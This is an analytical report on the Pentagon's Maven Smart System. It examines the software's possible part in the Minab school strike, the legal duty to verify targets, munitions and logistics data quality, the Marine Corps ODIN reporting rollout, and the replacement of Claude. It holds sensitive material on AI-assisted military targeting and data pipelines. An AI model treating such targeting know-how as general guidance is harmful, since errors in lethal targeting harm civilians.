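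A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. He argued that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can take in more information than human reviewers, and even an internet search might have revealed the school. But his sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, and much of what they told him was about how such a target would normally get onto a list rather than what happened in this case. They did not know whether anyone had asked for a computer-vision check.

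On 7 July CNN reported, citing three sources, that senior commanders had gone ahead despite warnings that the intelligence behind targets in Iran was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and that commanders ignored them for "expediency". The sources said that ignoring the warnings had directly contributed to the strike.

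Published accounts of CNN's report don't name that platform. If it was MSS, the software worked at least partly as its supporters would want, and people overrode it. If it was a separate system, the warnings may have disappeared before the targets reached MSS.

Bloomberg's September investigation, which cites people involved in the unreleased Pentagon review, is the most critical account of MSS. As EconoTimes describes it, military records still labeled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility, and MSS then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command personnel trusted these recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

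Erfan's summary of the same investigation does not mention a recommendation. He writes that some staff expected MSS to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. If that was its only failure, MSS may have displayed a target that people had chosen rather than proposing one itself. MSS could have both recommended the school and failed to flag bad intelligence, but the claim that it recommended the school rests on EconoTimes' retelling of what anonymous officials told Bloomberg.

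"Recommended" is also vague. It could mean that a computer-vision model classified the building as military, but in EconoTimes's account the label came before the recommendation, so MSS more likely selected or ranked the site from existing records. The false classification would then still be a human error, as officials said in March. Bloomberg adds a possible reason that nobody noticed the error in time.

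Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to MSS that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The additions suggest that MSS had no adequate check of this kind in February, but they aren't an admission of fault, since companies often improve products after accidents they did not cause.

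In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise. Even if he is right, that would not show how much the software contributed, because the person may have had only a recommendation and an outdated label to rely on.

### The duty to verify

The laws of war require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, a duty Just Security traces to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the rule is widely accepted as customary law, which binds the United States too. Article 52 adds that a site's status depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time". Having been part of a base in 2013 therefore does not by itself make a building a lawful target in 2026.

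Feasibility depends on the time and resources available. Forces under fire may have only seconds to decide, but the Minab building was a fixed site the military had known about for years. Its conversion was visible in commercial satellite images, and the United States had a large say in when the war began. According to Just Security, using data this old is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible. Under US doctrine, targeting officers are also supposed to review intelligence from all sources and validate old target coding before accepting it. A military lawyer takes part at each level of command, but one who sees only the outdated label has no reason to object.

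Using MSS does not remove this duty. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that the duty covers the entire targeting process, including any stage where AI supports a decision. On this view, officers can't treat a site's appearance on an MSS list as verification if the list merely repeats a database entry.

A failure to verify may break the law without being a war crime. Just Security argues that a war crime under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and that a mistake based on stale data falls well short of that standard. It considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, because prosecutors would only need to prove that someone had a duty to check and neglected it. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* takes the stricter view that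 a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness.

In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran took the stricter view, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in the Antiwar.com article *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. Anzalone also writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school. The mission did conclude that the missiles were aimed at the building and had not strayed from the base next door, but it did not conclude that those who aimed them knew children were inside.

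That conclusion also supports the data-failure explanation. If a missile had missed the base, that would have suggested a guidance fault, and the target record would have mattered much less.

The mission's finding is not legally binding. The US State Department dismissed it, noting that the United States had withdrawn from the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026), published in Lawfare, argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

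The warnings CNN reported in July could strengthen a case against individual commanders. Just Security had considered command responsibility unlikely without evidence that commanders were specifically warned of the misclassification. The reported warnings were about outdated intelligence in general, so they fall short of that. But a commander who had been told the data was unreliable would find it hard to argue that there was no reason to check it.

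### An inquiry that remains unpublished

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In a letter that month, quoted by Common Dreams, more than 120 Democrats in Congress asked Hegseth whether the military had used MSS to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. The Pentagon does not appear to have answered these questions publicly.

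An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings to the command in April. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported in July that the command had held the findings since. It had also let only a handful of officers read the interviews with service members, so commanders still ordering strikes could not learn from them.

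Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the last part of the three-stage damage assessment that normally follows a notable strike. The first two stages, which establish whether the strike hit and damaged its target, were complete within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One source attributed this to "damage control", but a US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The official added that the findings needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Both motives are possible, but the official's explanation wouldn't prevent the Pentagon from releasing a summary.

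About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account in July, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported further demands on 13 July. Trump told Fox News that month that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth, asking him to give a release date by 26 October. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to wait until after the 3 November midterm elections. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the findings.

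### Would a connected system have saved the school?

One argument for connecting more systems is that the military already had the right information, which an analyst had recorded almost seven years earlier. If that note had appeared beside the building on the map, a reviewer might have removed the target in minutes. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that connected systems and more AI would reduce such errors. Software could, for example, compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

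But Central Command already had MSS, which was supposed to bring its data together. The tool with the analyst's note may not have been connected to MSS by 2026, and that gap may have mattered more in the Minab strike than all the connections that worked. If the tool was connected, nobody acted on the note.

Even with a connection, the software would have had to match the note to the right building, and someone would have had to decide that an analyst's remark outweighed the official classification. MIDB, the older system still in place beneath the new one, would also have needed correcting, or the next person to consult it would have found the same mistake.

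CNN's report about the ignored warnings also weakens this argument, though not decisively, since it suggests that commanders had some of the information they needed and proceeded anyway. A warning that data is old is much easier to dismiss than a note that a building is a school. If the intelligence behind many of the targets was out of date, the same warning would have appeared repeatedly, and heeding it would have meant postponing much of the opening attack. A note about the school would have given commanders a reason to remove that one target.

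Others argue that MSS made the stale record more dangerous. Just Security suggests that if MSS took in old DIA codes without checking them, it may have "laundered" the error by giving it false analytical confidence. Bloomberg's account of staff who trusted the recommendations too much is consistent with this argument. So is the worry that people cannot verify targets at this speed, which critics repeated at a hearing in Washington in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. However, these general concerns are not evidence of what happened to the entry for Minab.

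The same kind of mistake happened long before MSS, and the Minab strike could have happened in much the same way without any AI. In 1999 the CIA gave the military erroneous data, based partly on outdated maps, that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the agency had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

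MSS also did not prevent anyone from checking the building between 2019 and 2026. A basic check may have been possible even shortly before the war. Assuming it takes half an hour per target to look at a recent image and search for the location online, a thousand targets would take 500 hours, which 20 people on 12-hour shifts could finish in about two days. Central Command's civilian-harm team would have needed about four days with its original ten members and six weeks with the one who remained. Some targets would take much longer than half an hour to check. Still, the number of people assigned to check targets probably mattered more than how quickly MSS could list them.

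Speed can affect that number, though. If software makes a list in minutes, leaders may conclude that they need fewer people or can order a larger attack at short notice. The people no longer needed may include some who would have noticed a mistake.

On the present evidence, the false label came from people and an outdated database, and MSS failed to catch it. MSS may also have made people less careful, but the evidence for that comes mostly from anonymous sources in one investigation. A connected system might have prevented the strike, but only if it had better connections and checks than the one Central Command had.

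### What would decide the matter

The most useful evidence would be the records of what users saw and did in MSS. These should show when the Minab site entered the system, which database it came from, and whether the software ranked or recommended it. They might also show whether users could see how old the data was and how long each reviewer had the target open. Boothby (2026) argues in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that an inquiry should examine all available information on the munition, whatever its classification. It should examine the MSS records on the same terms.

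If reviewers examined the site for a reasonable amount of time and found nothing wrong because the 2019 note was missing, the case for better data connections would be strong. If they approved it within seconds because MSS had put it near the top of a list, speed and misplaced trust would look like the larger problem. If MSS displayed the note or a clear warning about this building, it isn't clear that more data or time would have helped, because commanders already had the information they needed to call off the strike.

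One strike cannot show whether MSS makes such errors more or less common. To find out, the Pentagon would have to recheck the other targets from the first day and count how many had outdated entries. It could then compare the targets that staff approved quickly with those they reviewed for longer. That comparison would have to account for difficulty, because staff probably spent more time on the harder targets.

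The Pentagon could also run the original target list through the checks that Palantir has since added, first without the analyst's note and then with it. The number of alerts would matter as much as whether Minab was among them. If the software flagged the school and 20 other sites, a small team could have reviewed them all before the war. If it flagged 600, commanders would have faced much the same choice as they did in February, between delaying the attack and ignoring the warnings.

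## Munitions, logistics, readiness and budget data

The pace of the strikes on Iran strained US munitions stocks. According to Defense One, Stanley said in his talk on 8 September 2026 that the war had shown that planners had no good 90-day picture of munitions. He does not seem to have defined the term, but it presumably means a forecast of how many of each weapon the military will have over the next 90 days.

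Two weeks later, Stanley went further, telling the DefenseTalks conference on 22 September that the department had underestimated how long wars would last and questioning whether its supply chains could support this pace for months or years. According to Harper, he said his office was "really good at" tactical uses of data but "not good at" integrating supply chains and logistics all the way back to procurement, and to parts and materials the government has yet to receive. Because Stanley usually promotes MSS, his admission of a weakness is more credible than his praise.

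Senator Jim Banks says a "very real fear" of running out of munitions informs Congress's annual defence bill, according to a Reagan Foundation panel summary.

Stanley's remedy is "horizontal integration". A US military headquarters divides its staff into directorates, including intelligence, operations, logistics and resources, and each keeps its own data. MSS first joined intelligence data to operations data, which is enough to find and strike a target. A planner who wants to know whether the strikes can continue for three months also needs data from the logistics and resources staff, and from organizations outside the headquarters.

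### A forecast with invented numbers

Suppose the military has 3,000 missiles of one type, fires 40 a day and receives 5 a day from the factory. The stock falls by 35 a day and lasts about 86 days, four days short of the target. These numbers and those in the table are invented. The table shows what happens when only one record is wrong.

| Record | Who would normally hold it | Example of an error | Days forecast | Days the stock really lasts |
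|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles ready to fire | The services that own them, and their depots and units | 300 missiles need repair, but the record lists them as ready | 86 | 77 |
| Missiles fired per day | The combatant command's operations staff | Planners use an old rate of 40 when units now fire 50 | 86 | 67 |
| Missiles in transit | Transportation Command (Transcom) and the units at each end | The sending depot and the receiving base both count a shipment of 200 | 91 | 86 |
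| Deliveries from the factory | Acquisition offices and the manufacturer | Production has stopped, but the schedule still shows 5 a day | 86 | 75 |
| Funded orders | The comptroller and the services' budget offices | Planners count on 10 a day from an order that nobody has funded | 100 | 86 |

The double-counted shipment and the unfunded order may do the most harm because they raise the forecast above 90 days, so planners would see no reason to act. Late records also inflate the forecast. A stock count that is ten days old omits 400 missiles fired and 50 delivered, so the missiles run out ten days earlier than forecast.

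To last the full 90 days, the force in this example needs another 150 missiles. A commander could cover the shortfall by firing about 38 a day instead of 40. The force could also receive nearly seven a day instead of five, but that depends on contracts and factory capacity that the Pentagon may have had to arrange years before. A munitions forecast therefore has to account for procurement.

Getting the records is harder than doing this arithmetic, none of which needs AI. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Probasco's study of MSS, examined how AI could help resupply Army artillery units with ammunition and found that the main obstacle was access to data. Much of the data the software would need was held only by individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets of their own design. CSET still expects gains comparable to those the 18th Airborne Corps reported for targeting,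 but this is a projection from a case study.

### What is in use and what is planned

Transport is the one logistics function with good public evidence of MSS in use. Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) reports that Transcom had begun using the platform. When the Iran war began, Transcom's leaders moved data scientists from a separate building onto the floor of the operations centre. Staff brought them problems, and the data scientists had 24 hours to produce a first working version of a tool.

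Ryan Samuelson, Transcom's chief data and AI officer, said in an interview for Vincent's *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026) that tech experts embedded at Transcom built about 33 apps in MSS in the first two weeks. One app searched incoming State Department cables for news that could affect Transcom's work, such as limits on overflights or the use of bases. Another gave the commander, General Randall Reed, a summary of the past day's movements, including how many were late, in about 15 seconds. Four or five people used to spend hours on that summary.

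People used these tools during a war, which is stronger evidence than most claims about AI in logistics have. But Samuelson was describing his own team's work and gave no figures for how often the summaries were right. Only some of the prototypes are still in use. The summary reports what moved the previous day, which is much easier than forecasting what will be left in 90 days. Samuelson described it as replacing hours of staff work, not an older IT system.

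Reed has been more cautious about the data. In April he credited "smart" systems "of various kinds" with giving the commands a shared view of the disruption, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026). By September he listed "data scarcity" and "flawed synthetic data" among the remaining problems and said Transcom was still building an authoritative data layer. DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026) also reports that he warned enemies could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence".

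Most of the named tools for broader supply work appear to be separate from MSS. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to a House subcommittee in May, describes a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool that Indo-Pacific Command is developing with funding and advice from the CDAO. Stanley did not say that it was part of MSS or that anyone was using it yet. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores supplies for all the services, was running nearly 200 of its own AI bots by September (Konkel, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*, 2026). The Army has Weapons System 360, which shows leaders its supply chain, and ParaLine, an inventory app (Grant, *Army previews apps that put supply chain power into Soldier’s hands*, 2026).

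The Air Force may have further to go. In a paper summarized in Air University's *Epic Fury*, Rodrigues argues that the service should build logistics formally into its air operations centres so that missions do not depend on improvised coordination. Rodrigues also sees the war as a rare source of real data on how often parts fail and how long replacements take to arrive. A 90-day forecast would need such data too, because missiles are of little use while the aircraft that carry them are waiting for parts.

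Readiness, budgeting, and modeling and simulation are still only planned for MSS. In September the department was still "working to include" them. There seems to be no public example of a commander using MSS to check units' readiness or compare the cost of two plans. The CDAO has a separate simulation project, Ender's Foundry, and the Pentagon's main work on financial data takes place on the War Data Platform. The 90-day munitions picture also seems to be only a plan, as nobody has publicly said that it works.

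No public source appears to name a logistics, readiness or budget system that MSS has replaced. The systems officials do name are command tools. In his May statement, Stanley wrote that European Command had turned MSS into a command-and-control platform "to replace the legacy Common Operations Picture", the shared map of where forces are. The U.S. Army says MSS automates tasks that soldiers used to perform in older systems such as the Command Post Computing Environment. These two may be among Stanley's "six, eight, ten", and their functions are close to what MSS already did.

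### The War Data Platform and Advana

The War Data Platform grew out of Advana, short for "advancing analytics". In late 2017, Congress required the Pentagon to create a department-wide data repository. The chief financial officer's staff built Advana to pull records from business systems that mostly could not exchange data. Advana later moved to the CDAO and added logistics, readiness and many other kinds of data. By May 2025, it held about 65.7 petabytes (65.7 million gigabytes) from 437 systems.

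Advana's growth caused trouble. Andrew Mapes of the CDAO told Federal News Network that it had many tools that did not serve the whole department, and the article calls it a "victim of its own success". According to Defense One (2025), an earlier plan would have separated urgent military data from slower business records but kept the two connected, so that commanders could use supply and contract data in war planning. The Pentagon also planned follow-on contracts worth up to $15 billion over ten years, but cancelled the draft in July 2025 after many senior staff had left the CDAO.

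The Department of War's memo *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (9 January 2026) split Advana into three. The War Data Platform took over the core data layer. Advana for Financial Management kept the older applications that support the audit. A third team was to move or close the remaining applications.

In his May statement, Stanley calls the new War Data Platform the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence data, and MSS the "single pane of glass" through which people see it. This suggests a division of work, though not a strict one, since both teams connect data sources. During the Iran war, the War Data Platform team set up two-way data sharing with Transcom's GATES, which tracks air cargo and passengers, and TRAC2ES, which tracks patient movement. The MSS team connected new sources of intercepted signals and commercial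 data. The logistics records came through the War Data Platform, and any munitions data in MSS would probably depend on it as well.

Financial data follows a similar route. The Pentagon has failed eight times to get a clean audit opinion, meaning an auditor's finding that its accounts are reliable, and aims to get one for fiscal year 2028. Comptroller Jules Hurst said it was "not feasible" to modernize all the underlying systems in two years. *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026) reports that his staff are instead copying data from those systems into the War Data Platform. Most of the data comes from 70 critical systems, which will keep running. Databricks software takes the data in, and Palantir's Foundry reconciles the transactions. Palantir therefore helps process budget data, but through Foundry on the War Data Platform rather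 than through Maven.

Stanley said in June that the War Data Platform had added dozens of feeds during the war at commanders' request. Others doubt that the reorganization will solve the older problems. On 25 June the Pentagon awarded Accenture Federal Services a five-year contract, worth up to about $821 million, to integrate the platform. DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) quotes a former senior defense official who objected that the department had renamed a broken programme and then hired the same type of firm. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS asked why earlier contracts worth billions had not produced integrated data for operations and planning. The Pentagon replied that the initial order should deliver measurable results within six months, which would be around the end of December.

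### Who checks the numbers

The most detailed public evidence on the quality of this data comes from the Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). It covers the 387 systems that sent Advana non-financial data and reports that the CDAO had no platform-wide checks on whether that data arrived complete and valid, although it ran such checks on financial data. When a transfer failed, the source system's owners received Advana's error message only if they had signed up for notifications. The CDAO had no data-sharing agreement with 78 of the systems, so their owners may not have known what they were responsible for.

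In the missile example, the inventory feed might stop for a week without its owner noticing. The platform could then keep showing the old count, which would be 245 missiles too high by the end of the week.

The audit does not show that this has happened. The auditors did not test whether the data was correct, and users of the three systems they examined closely had written their own checks. Staff for senior leaders could give only limited examples of those leaders routinely using Advana's non-financial data. Still, the Inspector General said that decisions about munitions and the time needed to refill stocks affect the whole department. Wider use of this data through MSS would make any error more harmful.

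CDAO officials told the auditors that they had not thought the controls were required for a system as large and complicated as Advana. The Inspector General counted ten of the audit's twelve recommendations as unresolved. One was that, if the office chose not to run certain checks, it should display a banner warning users that the data might be inaccurate or incomplete. The banner seems a simple precaution after Minab, where an old record looked as reliable as a current one.

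Financial data has had more attention. The Department of War has announced that an independent examination found that the War Data Platform's controls over financial reporting were well designed and effective. This finding is good evidence that the accounts are reliable, but it does not cover the logistics and readiness data that a munitions forecast would also need.

### How far "everything app" fits

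An "everything app" usually means a phone app such as China's WeChat, in which people can send messages, shop and pay without opening another app. MSS comes closest to this in targeting, where a user can go from a detection to a strike order on one platform. In transport, it shows and summarizes data that other systems still produce. There is little public evidence that it shows or summarizes budget or readiness data.

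MSS could still become the one screen a commander needs, which would be useful and would not require the Pentagon to replace every inventory and accounting system first. But it would be an everything app only for viewing data. A planner who noticed that the count of 3,000 missiles was wrong would probably still have to ask the service that owns them to correct its records. Two-way sharing like that set up for GATES might one day let the planner send the correction from MSS, if the service agreed to accept it.

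## The Marine Corps rollout, with the Army and NATO for comparison

The Marine Corps is the clearest public case of MSS replacing an earlier way of working. Since 7 July 2026, a published order has required its units to file named routine situation reports through an app inside the platform. The Corps has also published much of its guidance on who may use MSS, so outsiders can follow its rollout more closely than those of the combatant commands.

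### From one network to all of them

In 2024, I Marine Expeditionary Force in California, one of the Corps' three largest fighting formations, urgently requested an AI-enabled command-and-control platform. Headquarters approved the idea in March 2025, and the Corps finalized a contract with Palantir on 15 August. The Corps said in a press release, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025), that this had taken less than five months from the request, but it seems to have counted from the approval. A limited number of users in each of the three formations had already tried MSS. The Corps does not appear to have published what they found.

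The licence was narrower than the press release's promise of access for "all Marines". The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025), signed the next day, offered accounts to people in listed commands who already had access to SIPRNet, the military's network for information classified up to secret. The list included headquarters, all three expeditionary forces, special operations, and the commands that handle training and logistics. It left the reserves for later. Eligible Marines had to register with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, then request an MSS account and wait for a manual review.

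A broader licence took effect on 1 October 2026. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that personnel at any echelon of the covered commands can now get an account on each network they have permission to use. An anonymous source told Vincent that this means unclassified, secret and top-secret versions of MSS. The Corps also added the reserves. The 2025 licence had already reached every echelon of most commands, so the main differences are the additional networks and the reserves, although headlines such as *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) presented the change as a service-wide release.

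The unclassified version could matter most for logistics, since many supply and maintenance staff probably do their daily work on the unclassified network. Marines will not all see the same map, however, because secret data can't appear on an unclassified screen. The Corps calls MSS "government-owned" in its new message. It did not disclose what it paid in 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps releases new guidance on Maven Smart System rollout* (2025), and did not immediately answer Vincent's question about the current contract's value.

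Project Dynamis is one of two teams leading the rollout. The Marine Corps formally established it on 10 September 2025 to modernize the Corps' part of CJADC2, and announced it in *Marine Corps Announces Project Dynamis to Accelerate AI-Powered Decision Advantage* (2025). The project's staff write the plan for introducing MSS, connect it to the Corps' other command systems and decide which units get training first. They also test equipment in exercises of 10 to 15 days, where vendors' engineers work beside Marines and fix problems before the next round. Colonel Arlon Smith, the project's director, described seven of these exercises in SIGNAL Media's *Project Dynamis Is Rewriting How Marines Fight and Share Data* (2026).

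Much less is public about the other team, Task Force Maven. The October message requires each command to appoint someone to lead its use of MSS. Commands headed by generals are asked to give that person's name to Project Dynamis and Task Force Maven, which then offer support. The Corps does not appear to have published the task force's size or explained how the two teams divide the work.

### How a situation report travels

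Units send situation reports, or SITREPs, to tell higher headquarters what they are doing and what condition they are in. Until July 2026, each unit wrote its report as text. The headquarters above it combined its units' reports into a new document and sent that to the next level, where staff did the same. The U.S. Marine Corps (2026) said in a press release that this process was time-consuming and left information in silos.

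The replacement is the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), an app in MSS. Marines fill in set fields instead of writing text, and ODIN takes some entries directly from existing databases. It combines the entries on a dashboard covering personnel, equipment readiness and logistics. Neighbouring units and commanders at every level above the unit should be able to see changes as they happen. The data follows the Joint Staff's requirements, which should make it easier to share with combatant commands.

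Suppose a company has 12 trucks and nine of them run. Under the old process, the company wrote this down, and its battalion, regiment and division each copied or summarized it, so a general might have seen one line about the whole division's trucks. With ODIN, someone enters the count once, or a maintenance database supplies it, and the general can in principle see both the total and which company is short. The Corps credits AI with combining the data, but most of the gain in this example comes from the fixed format and the shared database, since adding up truck counts requires very little AI.

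The fixed format could also lose detail. A company commander writing text could add that four of the nine trucks had worn tyres and would not last the week. A dashboard may simply count those four as ready. The Corps has not said publicly whether ODIN has a field for such comments. The staff who merged reports also had to read them, and might have questioned an odd number. If a database wrongly lists 11 trucks as ready, that number can now reach headquarters without anyone having typed it. But under the old process, staff could make a new mistake each time they copied a figure. The Corps could find out which problem is worse by comparing a sample of ODIN entries with inspections of the trucks. Its claims about reduced workload date from two weeks before the launch, and it does not appear to have published any results since.

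C4ISRNET's *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026) overstated what ODIN replaced by including after-action reviews, in which units record what went well or badly. Under the order, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026), active units still send those reviews to the training command within 30 days. Units also still send their official histories to the Marine Corps History Division as a single PDF with a signed cover page. The Corps' promise of a "definitive end to manual, document-centric reporting" is therefore true of situation reports at most. Even for those, the old rules on what units must report stay in force until the Corps finishes rewriting them.

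The ODIN order applied to the whole Corps from 7 July and told commanders to activate their MSS licences, but the Corps' own licence did not cover the reserve command until 1 October. Reservists assigned to units that used MSS could get access through those units. The rest apparently had to wait 12 weeks, unless the Corps made an arrangement it has not published.

ODIN is the closest public example of the move into readiness data that Stanley described in September. It is weaker evidence for his count of replaced systems, because it replaced a way of writing and forwarding documents, and the databases that feed it keep running. The Corps expects ODIN to become its "single source of truth" for operational data, a phrase Stanley uses for the War Data Platform. The Corps also treats MSS as one of several tools. Its July *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software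 Information Resource Manual* lists six software platforms and environments available across the service, including MSS, GenAI.mil and the War Data Platform.

### The Army's older system and NATO's version

MSS automates the tasks of the Command Post Computing Environment (CPCE), an older Army system that shows commanders where friendly and enemy forces are. The Army does not appear to have announced CPCE's retirement, and at least one unit was still moving off it in June 2026.

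That unit was the 166th Regional Support Group in Puerto Rico. Army trainers spent about a week there preparing it to switch to MSS before an exercise and later operations, according to the Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026). The group's commander said it had lacked immediate access to MSS. The trainers taught 12 soldiers and copied dashboards from the unit the group would replace, which they said put the group months ahead of schedule. Shared software lets a new unit start with tools its predecessor has already used.

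Something other than MSS may eventually replace CPCE. The Army is also developing Next Generation Command and Control, which the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) presents as the replacement for its fragmented older command systems. Only two divisions had tested it by late July, and officials said some parts might not go forward, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026) reports that an Army official said in August that every unit would get a piece of either this system or a related effort called C2NOW within about 30 months, or by early 2029. The full title of GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a federal audit published the same month, calls for "better schedule and cost information", so the date may well slip, and some units could be using CPCE for years yet.

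The Army's training lead, Mike Clowser, said in March that "Maven's use is being fielded so fast" that courses had to follow as quickly as possible. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes a planned eight-hour, hands-on course for operators. By June, the basic course took six hours, and soldiers who build dashboards and apps had a 40-hour course. The operators in Puerto Rico concentrated on maps and layers of data.

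Six hours of training may be enough to learn to read and update a map, but probably not to learn to notice when an AI model is failing, as soldiers did in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Short courses make sense for someone who only enters truck numbers. Someone who confirms targets needs much more practice, and the public course descriptions do not show where they would get it.

NATO bought a version of MSS in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Having the same software does not give allies the same data. According to CSIS, the disclosure tool in MSS tracks sharing policy, processes requests and automatically sends releasable material to partners' networks.

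### Counting users

The public figures mostly support Palantir's claim that the number of MSS users doubles every six months. When the total was about 20,000, Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year* reported that the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said it had quadrupled in a year, which is the same rate. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted by Harper, gave the later totals.

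| Date | Reported users | Users if the total had doubled every six months from 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | 20,000 |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | 50,000 |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | 127,000 |

The claim fits almost perfectly up to January 2026, but the total then seems to have taken about eight months to double, despite a war that Mazol linked to the growth. "More than 100,000" could mean a higher number, but an official promoting the system would probably have mentioned 125,000 if the total had reached it. CSIS's estimate of 80,000 for the spring of 2026 was therefore probably a little high. The growth is still very fast for military software.

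Mazol did not define "user". He spoke of people "using" Maven but also of people wanting to "sign up", and someone who opens an account may rarely use it. The Marine Corps has published a better measure, which counts recent use. Terrill reports that some 5,500 Marines used MSS in the month before an August 2026 summit on the system. That is about 3 percent of the Corps' roughly 170,000 active-duty members, although many Marines have no job that calls for it.

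The growing total partly reflects orders. Mazol said that "everybody wants this", and some surely do, but Marine Corps commanders had to activate their licences to comply with the ODIN order. A monthly count of active users across the whole department, broken down by type of work, would show much more clearly how far MSS has spread.

### Where the rollout is weakest

All eleven combatant commands can use MSS, but they may not share one connected system with the same data and functions. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that anonymous sources cautioned in the summer of 2026 that the Pentagon had disclosed little progress beyond "fragmented deployments". A Pentagon official did not directly answer when asked whether every combatant command had the latest tools. The Pentagon may be keeping its progress secret rather than failing to make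 any.

Computing power is another constraint. Mazol called it one of the department's biggest challenges, because the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund secure government-owned centres and portable computing for units in the field. Until these are available, the number of users could grow faster than the capacity to run AI for them.

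Poor connections may be the hardest problem for the Marines, who expect to operate in small groups within range of enemy weapons. MSS runs in the cloud, and a unit under electronic attack may not be able to reach it. AI that runs on local equipment could keep working, but Vincent (2026) reported from a workshop in Quantico that forward systems often run smaller, less capable models. What a unit can carry is limited by the equipment's size, its power and cooling needs, and the heat it gives off, which an enemy might detect.

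Project Dynamis is working on this with rugged servers the size of carry-on luggage and a mesh network from Anduril, a defence company. A mesh network passes data from one device to the next without relying on a single central link. Marines used such a network with MSS in a March 2026 exercise with the Army in Colorado, according to DVIDS's *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time*. If this works in combat, MSS will be much more useful to forward units, but those units will also depend on another company's product. The Army counts the older CPCE's need for its own bulky servers as a disadvantage, though those servers might help a command post that has lost its outside connection.

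ODIN will run into the same problem. The public order contains no procedure for a unit that cannot reach MSS, although the detailed task order may have one. Such a unit could presumably report by radio and have someone elsewhere enter the figures. If the radio fails too, the dashboard may keep showing nine trucks ready, from the unit's last report, after the unit has lost about half of them. Commanders would need the time of that report displayed as clearly as the truck count.

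## Removing Claude from the system

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace Claude, the LLM from the American company Anthropic that powered the generative AI in MSS. The Pentagon had ordered its removal after a dispute over what the military could use it for. The removal tested Palantir's claim that its software works with any company's model.

### What the language models do

The computer-vision models in MSS only label objects in images. An LLM is trained on much broader data, including websites, books and code, so staff can use one model to summarize a report, answer a question or compare two plans.

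Several tools rely on an LLM, according to unpublished Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed. With Maven Threads, users upload documents and ask questions about them in plain language. Maven Agent Studio offers assistants that can draw on an organization's information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who do not write code build and test small functions that call a model. Staff can also consult an LLM-powered library of disclosure policy when an ally asks for intelligence.

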